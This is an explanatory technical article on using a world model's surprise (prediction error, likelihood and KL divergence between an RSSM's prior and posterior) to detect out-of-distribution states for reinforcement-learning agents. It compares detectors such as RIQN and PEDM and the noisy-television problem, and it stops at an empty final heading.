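# Detecting out-of-distribution states with a world model's surprise

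## World models and what makes a state out of distribution

A world model is a neural network that predicts what an agent will observe next from its past observations and the action it has just chosen. Researchers build such models mostly for reinforcement learning, in which an agent (such as a robot or a game-playing program) learns by acting and collecting reward. The agent can practise on sequences the model generates, so it needs fewer real ones. A program can also compare each prediction with the real observation, and a large mismatch suggests that the agent has met conditions unlike those of its training. Researchers call such conditions out of distribution (OOD) and call the size of the mismatch surprise.

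A trained agent's policy and reward give little warning that a state is out of distribution. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2025) compared the surprise of an agent's world model with the entropy of its policy, which measures how evenly the agent spreads probability over the available actions. The two were only weakly related at every stage of training. An agent can apparently act as decisively in a broken environment as in a familiar one. Falling reward is also a poor warning because it comes after the damage, and it may come many steps late when rewards are sparse.

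### One step of a recurrent state-space model

*Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) introduced the recurrent state-space model (RSSM), the dominant design for agents that learn from images. The Dreamer agents use an RSSM as their world model. The third generation of Dreamer, described in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025), handled more than 150 tasks with one configuration. An RSSM predicts a compact latent state with two parts: a history vector h_t and a code z_t for the current situation. Each time step t runs as follows.

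1. A recurrent network updates the history: h_t = f(h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1}), where a_{t−1} is the action the agent has just taken.
2. From h_t alone, a second network computes the prior, p(z_t | h_t). This is a probability distribution over the codes that might describe the coming observation.
3. The observation x_t arrives, and an encoder computes the posterior, p(z_t | h_t, x_t), a distribution over the same codes that now takes the image into account.
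4. A decoder receives h_t and a code sampled from the posterior and reconstructs the image from them.

Other small networks predict the reward and whether the episode continues. Hafner and colleagues write the posterior as q. Zollicoffer and colleagues, who turned the model into a detector, write both the posterior and the prior as p, so the two differ only in that the posterior has x_t after the conditioning bar.

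The 2018 model used Gaussian distributions for the code. In the Dreamer version that Zollicoffer and colleagues tested, a code consists of 32 discrete variables with 32 possible values each, so the prior and the posterior are each a set of 32 small probability tables. The model combines a deterministic h_t with a random z_t because a purely deterministic network can predict only one future, and a purely random one has trouble carrying information over many steps. With both, the model can remember that the agent picked up a key some time ago and still allow for several possible futures.

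During training, the decoder must rebuild the image from the code, so the code has to keep information about the image. A second, competing term in the loss penalises the KL divergence (a measure of how far one distribution is from another) between posterior and prior, which trains the prior to predict the encoder's output. A well-trained RSSM therefore has a prior close to its posterior on states similar to its training data.

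The same network can run without observations. It samples a code from the prior, feeds it back into step 1 and repeats, which produces an imagined rollout. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these prior rollouts from "posterior-informed" ones, where each one-step prediction starts from a state that the latest observation has corrected. A detector that compares prior and posterior at every step makes posterior-informed predictions, so errors do not accumulate as they do in a long imagined rollout.

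The recurrent network can be replaced with a transformer or state-space layers. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses three Dreamer-type models, one with each architecture, and describes the prior-to-posterior loss as part of the recipe they share.

### Models that predict features

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) has no decoder. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) defines one with two equations. An encoder turns the observation into a feature vector, z_t = enc(x_t), and a predictor computes the next vector from it and the action, ẑ_{t+1} = pred(z_t, a_t). The prediction loss is the squared distance between ẑ_{t+1} and z_{t+1}, the encoding of the real next observation. Because the model doesn't have to reconstruct the image, the features can leave out detail that is hard to predict.

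That freedom allows a degenerate solution called collapse, in which the encoder maps every observation to the same vector. Every prediction is then perfect, but the features hold no information. A collapsed model would be useless as an alarm because its prediction error would stay at zero whatever happened. Maes and colleagues prevent collapse with a second loss term that pushes the feature vectors towards a Gaussian spread. Their model has 15 million parameters and trains on one graphics processor in a few hours. For the much larger *V-JEPA 2*, Assran and colleagues (2025) pretrained an encoder of up to a billion parameters on more than a million hours of video, then froze it and trained a 300-million-parameter predictor on a small amount of robot data.

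The difference that matters most for detection is that an RSSM predicts a distribution over next states, whereas a standard JEPA predicts a single point. *VJEPA* (Huang, 2026) shows that minimising the squared prediction error amounts to fitting a Gaussian with a fixed variance. Such a model can't indicate that some predictions are more certain than others, so an error of a given size counts as equally surprising whether the model was predicting a coin toss or a falling stone. The paper's variational version predicts a full distribution, but the supporting experiment uses a toy linear system with a noisy distractor.

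### What "out of distribution" means for a sequence

For an image classifier, the OOD question concerns one input at a time: does this picture resemble the training pictures? For an agent it concerns the interaction with the environment, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out. Training produces sequences of observations and actions, with probability

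P(x_1) · ∏_t π(a_t | past) · P(x_{t+1} | past, a_t)

where π is the agent's policy and "past" stands for everything up to that step. A sequence is out of distribution when this process would practically never produce it. One near-zero factor is enough, and that factor can sit between two frames that are each entirely ordinary.

A state can be out of distribution even when its image is familiar. MiniGrid is a family of small tile worlds for reinforcement learning, and in its DoorKey task the agent has to fetch a key, open a locked door and reach a goal behind it. Zollicoffer and colleagues trained an agent on this task and then changed the door so that it stays shut even when the agent uses the right key. When the agent tries to open the door, the history h_t contains the key and the command to open. In training this combination always led to an open door, so the prior puts nearly all its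 weight on codes for "open". The image x_t shows a shut door, so the encoder puts the posterior's weight on codes for "shut", and the two distributions barely overlap. Yet the image is among the most familiar to the agent, because in training it saw the same view just before every successful opening. Only the transition is abnormal, so a detector that judges single frames has no evidence of the change. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), a thesis that uses similar doors, notes that the agent must experience such a change to become aware of it.

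Papers differ in how they classify the ways a sequence can go wrong. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) separates changes to the observations ("sensory") from changes to the transition function ("semantic"). *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, 2026) divides one step of interaction into five components: the initial state, the observation mechanism, the execution of the policy, the transition dynamics and the reward. For a detector built on a world model, it is useful to distinguish four cases.

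A change in observations alters what the agent receives but not the world itself. For example, a vehicle that learned to drive by day may now drive at night, or a camera's images may fill with noise.

When the dynamics change, the same action leads to a different result, though the images may look exactly as before. For example, tyres might lose grip, a robot's shin might be made longer, or a door might jam.

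Faulty action execution means that the agent commands one thing and its body does another. In one of Zollicoffer and colleagues' tests, every movement command has the opposite effect. Nasvytis and colleagues' definition would class this as a semantic change, because the function from commanded action to next state is different. A world model that receives only the command may be unable to distinguish a slipping gearbox from a slippery road, but the two need different repairs, which is a reason for Wibowo's finer division. Wibowo found that none of the reviewed studies tested a change in the observation mechanism or in action execution, but Zollicoffer and colleagues test both.

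The remaining case is a gap in coverage, in which the world has not changed but the agent reaches a state that was possible during training and that its policy never visited. In the DoorKey task, the trained agent always walks from left to right, so it has no reason to look at the back of the door. If it starts on the right-hand side, the world model flags the back of the door as novel. In the formula above, the environment's factors are intact, but the starting position and π made the training weight of the sequence close to zero. Zollicoffer and colleagues call this detection "technically correct", and it disappeared when they trained the agent from both sides. It is a false alarm if the operator wants to detect only changes in the world, but not if the operator wants to know where the agent lacks experience, and surprise alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

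### Lasting novelty and the one-off anomaly

A door can also jam once and open at the next attempt. Zollicoffer and colleagues use "novelty" only for a permanent change in observations or dynamics, and call a one-time error of a sensor or a transition an "anomaly". *NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022), a toolkit that supplies altered versions of MiniGrid worlds, similarly distinguishes a novelty, which replaces the distribution, from an outlier, which is a stray point under a distribution that still holds. Usage varies, and Nasvytis and colleagues call lasting changes anomalies too. A temporary jam and a permanent change produce the same surprise at the first failed attempt to open the door. Telling them apart requires further evidence, which a detector that scores each step in isolation does not gather.

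A novelty need not be harmful. Balloch and colleagues classify novelties by their effect on the best route to the goal. A door that suddenly needs two keys lengthens the route, a door that no longer needs a key shortens it, and a door that needs a different key leaves its length unchanged. Surprise doesn't indicate whether a change helps or hurts the agent, so a helpful change can trigger the detector as readily as a harmful one. The agent also has to observe a change to be surprised by it. Balloch and colleagues note that an agent that has stopped exploring may keep fetching a key for a door that is no longer locked. Its observations will match its predictions as long as its habits keep it from discovering the change.

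### Surprise relative to what?

Training drives the prior towards the posterior on the sequences that the agent collects, so a wide gap between them is evidence that the present sequence differs from those sequences. This is the central idea of surprise-based detection, and it also applies to prediction error in a JEPA. The evidence is limited because training constrains the gap only on average and only on familiar sequences, so an unfamiliar sequence may be easy to predict and a familiar one may be hard. Any surprise score therefore has to specify what the surprise is relative to. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, write the score as a distance between the predictor's output and the encoded outcome, and conclude that it measures prediction difficulty in the chosen representation. The difficulty may come from a physical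 violation, but also from appearance, motion or ordinary model error. In the earlier example of the shut door, if the encoder's features leave out whether the door is open, the prediction and the outcome will agree, and the score will stay flat while the agent pushes against the door.

Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the world that no amount of data removes. If doors jammed one time in ten during training, a good prior gives "shut" a probability of one tenth. Epistemic uncertainty is the model's lack of knowledge, which more data would reduce, as when the agent has opened a door only twice. An OOD detector is meant to detect epistemic uncertainty, but either kind can cause a large prediction error.

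### How researchers score a detector

Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, built benchmarks in which a change occurs at a random time, and judged detectors by three measures that later work also uses. One is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (often just AUC), which is the chance that a detector scores a random shifted case above a random normal one. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC doesn't require choosing an alarm threshold, so it doesn't measure how a detector will perform at a particular one.

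The false-alarm rate is the share of normal cases that set off the alarm, and it depends heavily on whether a case is a step or an episode. If the steps are independent, a rate of 1% per step gives a 63% chance of at least one false alarm over an episode of 100 steps.

Detection delay is the number of steps from when a change first becomes visible to when the detector raises an alarm. For the shut door, Zollicoffer and colleagues count from when the agent tries to open it, because the change can't be detected before then. For a strip of lava that appears near the goal, they count from when the lava comes into view. Danesh and Fern add that how far ahead the model predicts affects both the delay and the type of change a detector can pick up. Reports of delay should also include the false-alarm rate, because a detector that raises an alarm at every step has a delay of zero.

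## Prediction error as surprise

The most direct surprise score is the prediction error, the distance between the outcome that the world model predicted and the outcome that the agent then observed:

e_{t+1} = d(ŷ_{t+1}, y_{t+1})

Here ŷ_{t+1} is the prediction from the past and the chosen action, y_{t+1} is the actual outcome, and d is a measure of distance. The detector raises an alarm when e_{t+1} exceeds a threshold. The designer must choose what y consists of and which d to use, and both choices affect which changes set off the alarm.

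### Pixels, features and likelihoods

With pixel error, y is the camera image and d is usually the squared difference summed over all pixels, so every pixel has equal weight. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and a 20-pixel object vanishes from a 64 × 64 image, changing each of the object's pixels by 1. The squared error rises by 20. If a passing cloud instead darkens every pixel by 0.1, the error rises by about 41, so the harmless change gets the higher score.

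Much of the evidence on how prediction errors behave comes from research on curiosity. A curious agent receives its world model's prediction error as a reward, which drives it towards whatever the model can't yet predict. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on this reward alone in 54 simulated environments. When they compared several prediction targets on eight Atari games and Super Mario Bros., raw pixels did badly throughout. They think this is probably because a good model is hard to learn in pixel space and small irrelevant details may dominate the error.

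A latent distance compares feature vectors instead of images. The score is ‖φ̂(x_{t+1}) − φ(x_{t+1})‖², where φ is the encoder and φ̂ is the model's prediction of the encoder's output. A JEPA minimises this same loss, so a detector can reuse it without an extra network.

A model that predicts a whole distribution also allows a score based on probability. The surprisal of an outcome is −log p(y), which is large when the model gave that outcome little probability. For a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this negative log-likelihood (NLL) is

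−log p(y) = (y − μ)² / (2σ²) + log σ + ½ log 2π

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2023) trains its detector's networks with this loss, so each network learns a variance as well as a mean.

Dividing by the variance changes how much a prediction error counts. Suppose a model predicts that a thrown ball will come to rest at 2.0 metres, but the ball stops at 2.3. The model predicts a standard deviation of σ = 0.1 metres on smooth felt and σ = 0.5 metres on gravel.

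| Surface | Miss | Squared error | Miss in standard deviations | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt (σ = 0.1) | 0.3 | 0.09 | 3.0 | 3.12 |
| Gravel (σ = 0.5) | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.6 | 0.41 |

The squared error is the same in both cases, but a miss of this size is rare on felt and ordinary on gravel. However, the NLL's log σ term raises the score wherever the model predicts a wide spread. On ground so rough that σ = 1, a ball that stops exactly at the predicted point scores 0.92, while a miss of two standard deviations on felt scores only 0.62. A detector can avoid this by dividing the error by σ and leaving out the logarithm. *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (2026), a detector for robots, divides its errors by the predicted standard deviation so that they count for less where the model is uncertain.

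Dividing the prediction error by the predicted spread σ helps only if σ is accurate. The network also learned σ from normal data, and on an unfamiliar input it may predict a σ so large that even a large error gives a low score. One precaution is to monitor σ as well. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) defines two separate scores for a two-armed robot, one from the prediction error and one from the average predicted σ.

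### The premises behind the alarm

The argument for using prediction error as an alarm has three premises:

1. The model predicts normal transitions well.
2. The model predicts abnormal transitions badly.
3. The error that remains on normal data is small and steady, so a threshold can sit just above it.

*Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) relies on all three. Its detector predicts several steps ahead and averages the errors in the predicted observations and reward over those steps. With a fully trained model, both errors stayed largely flat, and a simple threshold was enough. The paper also assumes that the policy will lack confidence wherever the model's error is high, because the policy and the model learned from the same data. Zollicoffer and colleagues found that surprise and policy entropy are only weakly related,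 which counts against this assumption.

Training supports the first premise directly, but only where the agent has collected enough data. Haider and colleagues describe a difficult case in two of their simulated tasks, CartPole (a cart balances a pole) and Pusher (a robot arm pushes an object). Each episode begins with a short movement from the starting position to a stable one, where the robot stays. This movement is normal, but it supplies only a small part of the training data, and the model's error was slightly higher there than later in the episode. In a less well-trained model, the same gap could cause a false alarm at the start of every episode.

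The second premise has no such support. The training data contain no abnormal transitions, so a large error on such a transition is a side effect of the model's failure to generalise, and a better model may make smaller errors. For example, a model that has learned how wooden blocks slide may correctly predict the path of a metal block, so the error stays low even though the metal block is out of distribution. Failing to detect it is serious if the policy generalises less well than the model. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) makes the related criticism that Haider and colleagues' method, which is built to detect altered transitions, can't identify an unfamiliar state as the cause of a problem. Reconstruction scores have a similar weakness. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, warn that an autoencoder, a network trained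 to compress and rebuild its input, can rebuild some abnormal inputs too well.

### The noisy television

The third premise fails when part of the normal world is random. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) identified this problem in curious agents. Schmidhuber had earlier proposed rewarding an agent whenever its world model's prediction was wrong, expecting the agent to grow "bored" as the model improved. But the model never improves on the random part of the environment, so the agent keeps returning there.

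His remedy was a second network, the confidence module, which learns the first network's usual error in each situation. The agent then receives a reward when the model becomes more reliable. In a test world with 100 states, some with random reactions and some with fixed ones, the model's error on the fixed reactions fell up to ten times faster than under random exploration. The confidence module also helps with detection, because an error is stronger evidence of an out-of-distribution state when it exceeds the usual error for that situation. A predicted variance serves the same purpose.

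The usual example of the problem is a television showing white noise. Every frame is new and no pixel is predictable, so the prediction error stays high for as long as the agent watches. *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007) describes an agent in front of such a screen. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) also uses the example and credits it to Schmidhuber (2010).

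Burda and colleagues added a television to a simulated maze of nine rooms, along with an action that changes the channel at random. The maze gives a reward only when the agent reaches the goal in the furthest room. With the television, agents learned to reach the goal far more slowly, although some eventually did so consistently. A perfect model would not have helped, because the average surprisal of a random event under a perfect model equals the event's entropy, which is above zero. Burda and colleagues add that a world without randomness can cause the same problem if the model is too simple, the learning algorithm is poor or the agent can't observe everything that matters.

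A detector doesn't choose where the agent goes, so it can't draw the agent to the television. But the television still makes the minimum error in normal states high. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) uses a grid world in which this minimum is easy to calculate. Each cell shows a picture of 200 black or white pixels. In half of the grid the picture never changes, and in the other half each pixel is equally likely to be black or white on every visit. The best prediction for each of these random pixels is 0.5, halfway between black and white, which is always off by 0.5. The total distance between the prediction and the picture is therefore √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07, and training can't reduce it.

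A single threshold for the whole grid has to be above 7.07, or the random half will set off the alarm all the time. If a fault then flips 49 pixels in a cell whose picture never changed during training, the alarm doesn't go off, because the error is only √49 = 7 even if the model predicted the old picture perfectly. Faults in the random half are even harder to detect. If the television breaks and the screen goes black, each pixel still differs from the prediction by 0.5, so the error is again exactly 7.07. The NLL doesn't help here, because a black screen is as probable as any other picture under fair coin tosses. The sign of the fault is that the same picture repeats, which a score for single steps ignores.

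*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) distinguishes a television that is already on from one that the agent switches on by pressing a button. If the television is already on, an operator can measure the prediction error it causes in advance and set the threshold to account for it. When the agent switches it on, the error may rise suddenly and resemble a change in the world, especially if the agent rarely pressed the button during training.

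### Leaving the noise out of the features

Pathak and colleagues tried to remove the noise before measuring the error. Their example is an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. No model can predict this movement pixel by pixel, and it doesn't affect the agent. They trained the encoder on an inverse dynamics task, in which a network uses the features of two consecutive observations to predict the action the agent took between them. The movement of the leaves doesn't help with this task, so training doesn't push the encoder to represent it. A second network predicts the next features from the current features and the action, and its error is the curiosity reward.

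The television in Burda and colleagues' experiment also slowed agents that used these features. A likely reason is that the agent controls the channel, so the encoder has to represent a change of picture to recognise the channel-changing action, and this brings the noise back into the features.

Leaving things out also has a drawback, as in the example of the shut door, because the score can't reflect a change that the features don't record. Smoke in the far corner of a room doesn't help to infer the agent's last action, so an encoder trained on inverse dynamics may discard it, and the error will then stay flat as the smoke spreads. Burda and colleagues call features "sufficient" if they keep all the important information. They rate pixels as sufficient, since pixels keep everything, including the leaves. They rate inverse dynamics features only as "maybe", because these may omit important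 things that the agent can't immediately affect.

Latent errors also have no common scale across models. Multiplying every feature of an encoder by ten and adjusting the predictor to match makes the squared error a hundred times larger without changing the information the model holds. The number of features and the way the model normalises them also affect the scale. Hristov and colleagues therefore compare error sizes only within one model. The scale can still shift while the encoder is learning, so a threshold may need to be set again after further training.

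*Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* records a set of normal trajectories and expresses each new error as a distance from the normal errors, in standard deviations. This makes errors comparable, but the cause of a high error remains ambiguous. Hristov and colleagues also found that some impossible events produced lower errors than possible ones.

### RIQN: averaging the error over sampled futures

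Another way to deal with chance is to predict many possible outcomes. Danesh and Fern's *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* does this with a recurrent implicit quantile network (RIQN), which has memory and generates samples from a distribution without assuming that the distribution has a particular shape.

1. A trained policy runs in the normal environment and produces 10,000 trajectories. The observations are short lists of 4 to 28 numbers that describe the state, not images.
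2. For each of these numbers, an RIQN learns the distribution of the next value from past observations. The agent's actions are not among the inputs.
3. To predict Δ steps ahead, the detector feeds each sampled observation back into the network, as in an imagined rollout. This is autoregressive prediction.
4. Five separately trained models each produce eight samples. The score is the average absolute distance between these 40 samples and the real observation.

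Danesh and Fern tested the detector on three small control tasks and four simulated legged robots. With one-step predictions, AUROC for sensor faults was above 0.97 in six of the seven environments and 0.74 in the other. Altered dynamics, such as wind, different gravity or weaker motors, were harder to detect, with AUROC between 0.78 and 0.87. Using five models instead of one raised AUROC by about 0.03 to 0.08. On Acrobot, a task with a two-part swinging arm, removing recurrent memory lowered AUROC from 0.89 to 0.78.

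Predicting further ahead helped with sensor drift, in which a small error grows over time. A one-step model receives the drifting readings as input, so each new reading looks consistent with the last, and the mismatch appears only over a longer period. One-step prediction worked best for most other sensor faults. A longer horizon also raises the minimum detection delay, because a detector that uses predictions made Δ steps earlier has a delay of at least Δ.

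The detector's main weakness was false alarms. It added up scores over time to decide when to raise an alarm, and it raised false alarms at 7% to 17% of normal steps. Danesh and Fern considered this rate far too high for practical use and called for an improvement of orders of magnitude.

### PEDM: taking the smallest error

Haider and colleagues' probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM) uses the agent's action to predict only one step ahead. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats it as the strongest existing baseline that uses actions.

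1. The trained policy runs for 50 normal episodes. The detector learns from 45 of them and keeps 5 for setting the threshold.
2. Five networks learn to predict the next state from the current state and action. Each trains on its own random resample of the data and outputs a mean and a variance for every state variable.
3. At each step, the detector draws 200 samples from each network, which gives 1,000 candidate next states.
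4. It computes the mean squared difference between each candidate and the real next state.
5. The smallest of these 1,000 errors is the surprise score.

Taking the minimum means that the detector accepts a transition as normal if just one sample is close to the real outcome. Suppose a state has a single variable, all five networks agree, and the real outcome is 1.0 from the predicted mean. If σ = 0.5, the outcome is two standard deviations away, which sometimes happens by chance. Among 1,000 samples, one will almost certainly land very close to the outcome, so the smallest error is near zero. If σ = 0.1, the outcome is ten standard deviations away. The sample closest to it is typically only about 0.32 from the mean, so the smallest squared error is about 0.46. Averaging over the samples would instead make the two-standard-deviation outcome look more surprising, with an expected squared error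 of 1.25 compared with 1.01 for the ten-standard-deviation outcome.

This tolerance depends on the number of state variables. Haider and colleagues note that with enough samples the smallest error would approach zero even for abnormal outcomes, although they did not observe this in tasks with 5 to 23 variables. With many random variables, the smallest error can stay large even for normal outcomes. For the 200-pixel television in *Curiosity-Critic*, the best of 1,000 random pictures would still be wrong in about 77 pixels, so taking the smallest error would not remove the noise.

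Haider and colleagues tested PEDM on CartPole, Pusher, the running robot HalfCheetah and the robot arm Reacher. They changed body masses, altered the agent's actions before execution or pushed the robot with an outside force. For severe changes they also compared different scores computed from the same five networks, by AUROC:

| Score | CartPole | HalfCheetah | Pusher | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
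| Smallest sampled error | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Likelihood of the outcome | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Variance of the samples | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The likelihood did worse than the smallest error in every task, and the gap was widest on HalfCheetah, which has the most state variables. When there are many dimensions, even a tiny prediction error can make a normal outcome look extremely improbable. The variance, which doesn't use the real outcome, performed close to chance in two tasks.

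CartPole shows the value of including the action. The policy corrected for the disturbances so well that its reward fell by only 2%, and the states remained similar to those seen in training. PEDM, which compares each action with its immediate result, scored 0.96, while no other detector in the comparison scored above 0.65. With changes of about 1%, PEDM scored between 0.47 and 0.58, close to guessing. Haider and colleagues consider these misses acceptable because the policy's reward hardly changed.

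RIQN scored only 0.42 to 0.67 on the severe changes, but this probably understates its performance because it was trained on data from 50 episodes, whereas Danesh and Fern used 10,000 trajectories. On Danesh and Fern's sensor faults, PEDM beat RIQN's published averages in three environments and fell below them in four. Haider and colleagues could not reproduce the published RIQN results. Sensor drift was again a weak point, with an AUROC of 0.57 on CartPole.

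PEDM's error fluctuated too much on normal data for one threshold rule to suit every task. Haider and colleagues scored the alarms by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of abnormal steps detected. Setting the threshold at the largest error on the held-out normal episodes gave an F1 of 0.92 on CartPole but only 0.60 on HalfCheetah. HalfCheetah's episodes are at least five times as long, so its held-out data contained more error peaks, and the highest set the threshold too high. Using the average error as the threshold raised the F1 to 0.83 on HalfCheetah but lowered it to 0.62 on CartPole.

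## KL divergence between the predicted and the observed latent state

RIQN and PEDM both rely on samples to cover the outcomes that their networks allow. An RSSM doesn't need samples for this, because its prior, which uses only the history, and its posterior, which also uses the new image, are complete distributions over the same code. KL surprise is the KL divergence between them:

KL[p(z_t | h_t, x_t) ‖ p(z_t | h_t)] = E[ln p(z_t | h_t, x_t) − ln p(z_t | h_t)]

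The expectation E is an average over codes sampled from the posterior. The result is in nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. KL surprise is zero if the image leaves the prior unchanged, and it grows as the posterior puts more weight on codes that had little probability under the prior. Zollicoffer and colleagues build their novelty detector on this quantity.

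### A term of the training loss

Training an RSSM aims to make the training images as probable as possible under the model. The probability of one image, p(x_t | h_t), is a sum over every code that might have produced it, which takes too much computation to evaluate. Hafner and colleagues, who introduced the RSSM in 2018, therefore maximise a lower bound on log p(x_t | h_t).

1. The probability of the image is the average of p(x_t | h_t, z_t) over codes from the prior.
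2. Reweighting lets the average run over codes from the posterior instead: p(x_t | h_t) = E[p(x_t | h_t, z_t) · p(z_t | h_t) / p(z_t | h_t, x_t)].
3. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality). Moving the logarithm inside the average therefore gives

ln p(x_t | h_t) ≥ E[ln p(x_t | h_t, z_t)] − KL[p(z_t | h_t, x_t) ‖ p(z_t | h_t)]

The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound (ELBO). It equals a reconstruction term, which is high when the decoder can rebuild the image from the code, minus the KL surprise. Maximising the bound pushes KL surprise down on the sequences the agent collects. Zollicoffer and colleagues plotted the average KL during training for an agent in an unchanged MiniGrid world, and found that it settled and then fell steadily.

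Negating the bound shows that the surprisal of the image, −ln p(x_t | h_t), is at most the KL plus the reconstruction loss. KL surprise therefore covers only the part of the mismatch that the encoder captures in the latent code, and the rest shows up in the reconstruction loss.

Computing the score adds almost no work at run time. A Dreamer agent already computes the posterior, because its policy chooses actions from h_t and a code sampled from the posterior. The detector adds one pass through the small network that outputs the prior, and a sum. It needs no decoder or further training.

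### Closed forms and a worked example

Neither type of code requires sampling to evaluate the KL. For a Gaussian code, let the posterior have mean μ_q and standard deviation σ_q, and let the prior have μ_p and σ_p. Each dimension of the code contributes

KL = ln(σ_p / σ_q) + (σ_q² + (μ_q − μ_p)²) / (2σ_p²) − ½

and the dimensions add up, because the RSSM treats them as independent. For a code made of discrete variables, let q_ik and p_ik be the posterior and prior probabilities that variable i takes value k. Then

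KL = Σ_i Σ_k q_ik · ln(q_ik / p_ik)

With 32 variables of 32 values each, this is a sum of 1,024 terms.

Suppose a one-dimensional Gaussian code has the posterior N(2, 0.5²) and a prior centred at 0. The table shows the KL for three priors that differ only in standard deviation.

| Prior σ | Squared distance between means | KL from the miss | KL from the narrower spread | KL surprise (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
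| 0.5 | 4 | 8.00 | 0.00 | 8.0 |
| 1 | 4 | 2.00 | 0.32 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 1.4 |

A latent distance would give the same score in all three cases. Like the Gaussian NLL, the KL divides the squared prediction error by the predicted variance, but it also depends on how certain the posterior is.

The "narrower spread" column is the KL that would remain if the prior had predicted the mean exactly. Seeing the image would still reduce the uncertainty from σ = 2 to σ = 0.5, and that reduction alone accounts for 0.92 nats. A vague prior can therefore still produce a high score. In this example, as the prior σ increases, the KL falls to a minimum at about σ = 2.1 and then rises, reaching 2.5 nats at σ = 10.

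With discrete codes, the shut door from the first section works similarly. If the prior gives "open" a probability of 0.99 and the posterior gives "shut" 0.99, the KL is 4.5 nats. If the door jammed one time in ten during training, so that the prior gives "shut" 0.1, a posterior that is certain of "shut" gives a KL of ln 10, or 2.3 nats. Whenever the posterior is certain, the KL equals the surprisal of the code under the prior.

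### Three quantities called surprise

*A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) compares 18 technical definitions of surprise from neuroscience and machine learning. In its opening example, a person expects sun from the weather forecast and opens the curtains to find snow. The person may be surprised because the expectation was wrong, or because they must now trust the forecast less. Three of the definitions matter for world models.

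Shannon surprise is another name for surprisal, −ln p(x_t | past). If snow has a 1% chance and it snows, the surprisal is 4.6 nats, regardless of what the observer learns from it.

Itti and Baldi introduced Bayesian surprise, which measures how much an observation changes an observer's beliefs. It is the KL divergence between the beliefs before and after the observation. In its original form, the beliefs are about a model's parameters, such as the reliability of a forecast. *Balancing New Against Old Information* (2016) adds Shannon surprise to Bayesian surprise and calls the sum "raw surprise".

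Parameter information gain applies the same idea to the weights of a neural network. *VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) uses a Bayesian neural network as its world model, in which each weight has a probability distribution instead of a single value. The curiosity reward is the KL divergence between the weight distributions after and before the network learns from a new transition. *Information Maximizing Exploration with a Latent Dynamics Model* (2018) applies this method to a model that predicts latent states, but the KL divergence still compares weight distributions.

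KL surprise in an RSSM has the form of Bayesian surprise, and Zollicoffer and colleagues cite Itti and Baldi for it. But it measures a change in belief about the current state z_t, not about the model, whose weights stay fixed while the detector runs. An image can therefore change this belief a great deal without containing any new information about how the world works.

A television with 16 equally likely channels illustrates the difference. A perfect model gives each channel a prior probability of 1/16. When the channel switches, the picture shows which one is on, and the KL is ln 16, or 2.8 nats. The KL stays the same at every later switch, because the model has nothing left to learn and the next channel is still random. After 1,000 switches, an observer who estimates the 16 probabilities by counting gains only about 0.0075 nats of information about them from the next switch.

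Shannon surprise and KL surprise are equal in this example if each channel always shows the same picture. If static also covers the screen, every random pixel adds to the Shannon surprise, but the KL stays at 2.8 nats as long as the code records only the channel. In general, if the posterior is exact, the KL equals the Shannon surprise minus the average surprisal of the image given the code. KL surprise therefore counts only the randomness that the code records.

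A parameter-based score would avoid the false alarms from the television, but it requires a model update for every transition. *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) also points out that each new observation changes the beliefs less as data accumulate, so the score can miss rare but important anomalies. KL surprise does not shrink with more data in this way, because the prior is a new prediction at each step. An event with a prior probability of one in a thousand still scores 6.9 nats after a million steps if the posterior is certain.

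The order of the two distributions also matters. *Human Perception of Surprise* (2018) gives Bayesian surprise in both directions. Modirshanechi and colleagues put the prior first, whereas the RSSM puts the posterior first. With the prior first, the KL for the three Gaussian priors in the table is 8.0, 8.8 and 14.1 nats, rising as the prior becomes vaguer. A detector that used this order would give higher surprise scores to less certain predictions, which is the opposite of what the training loss does.

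### Randomness in experiments

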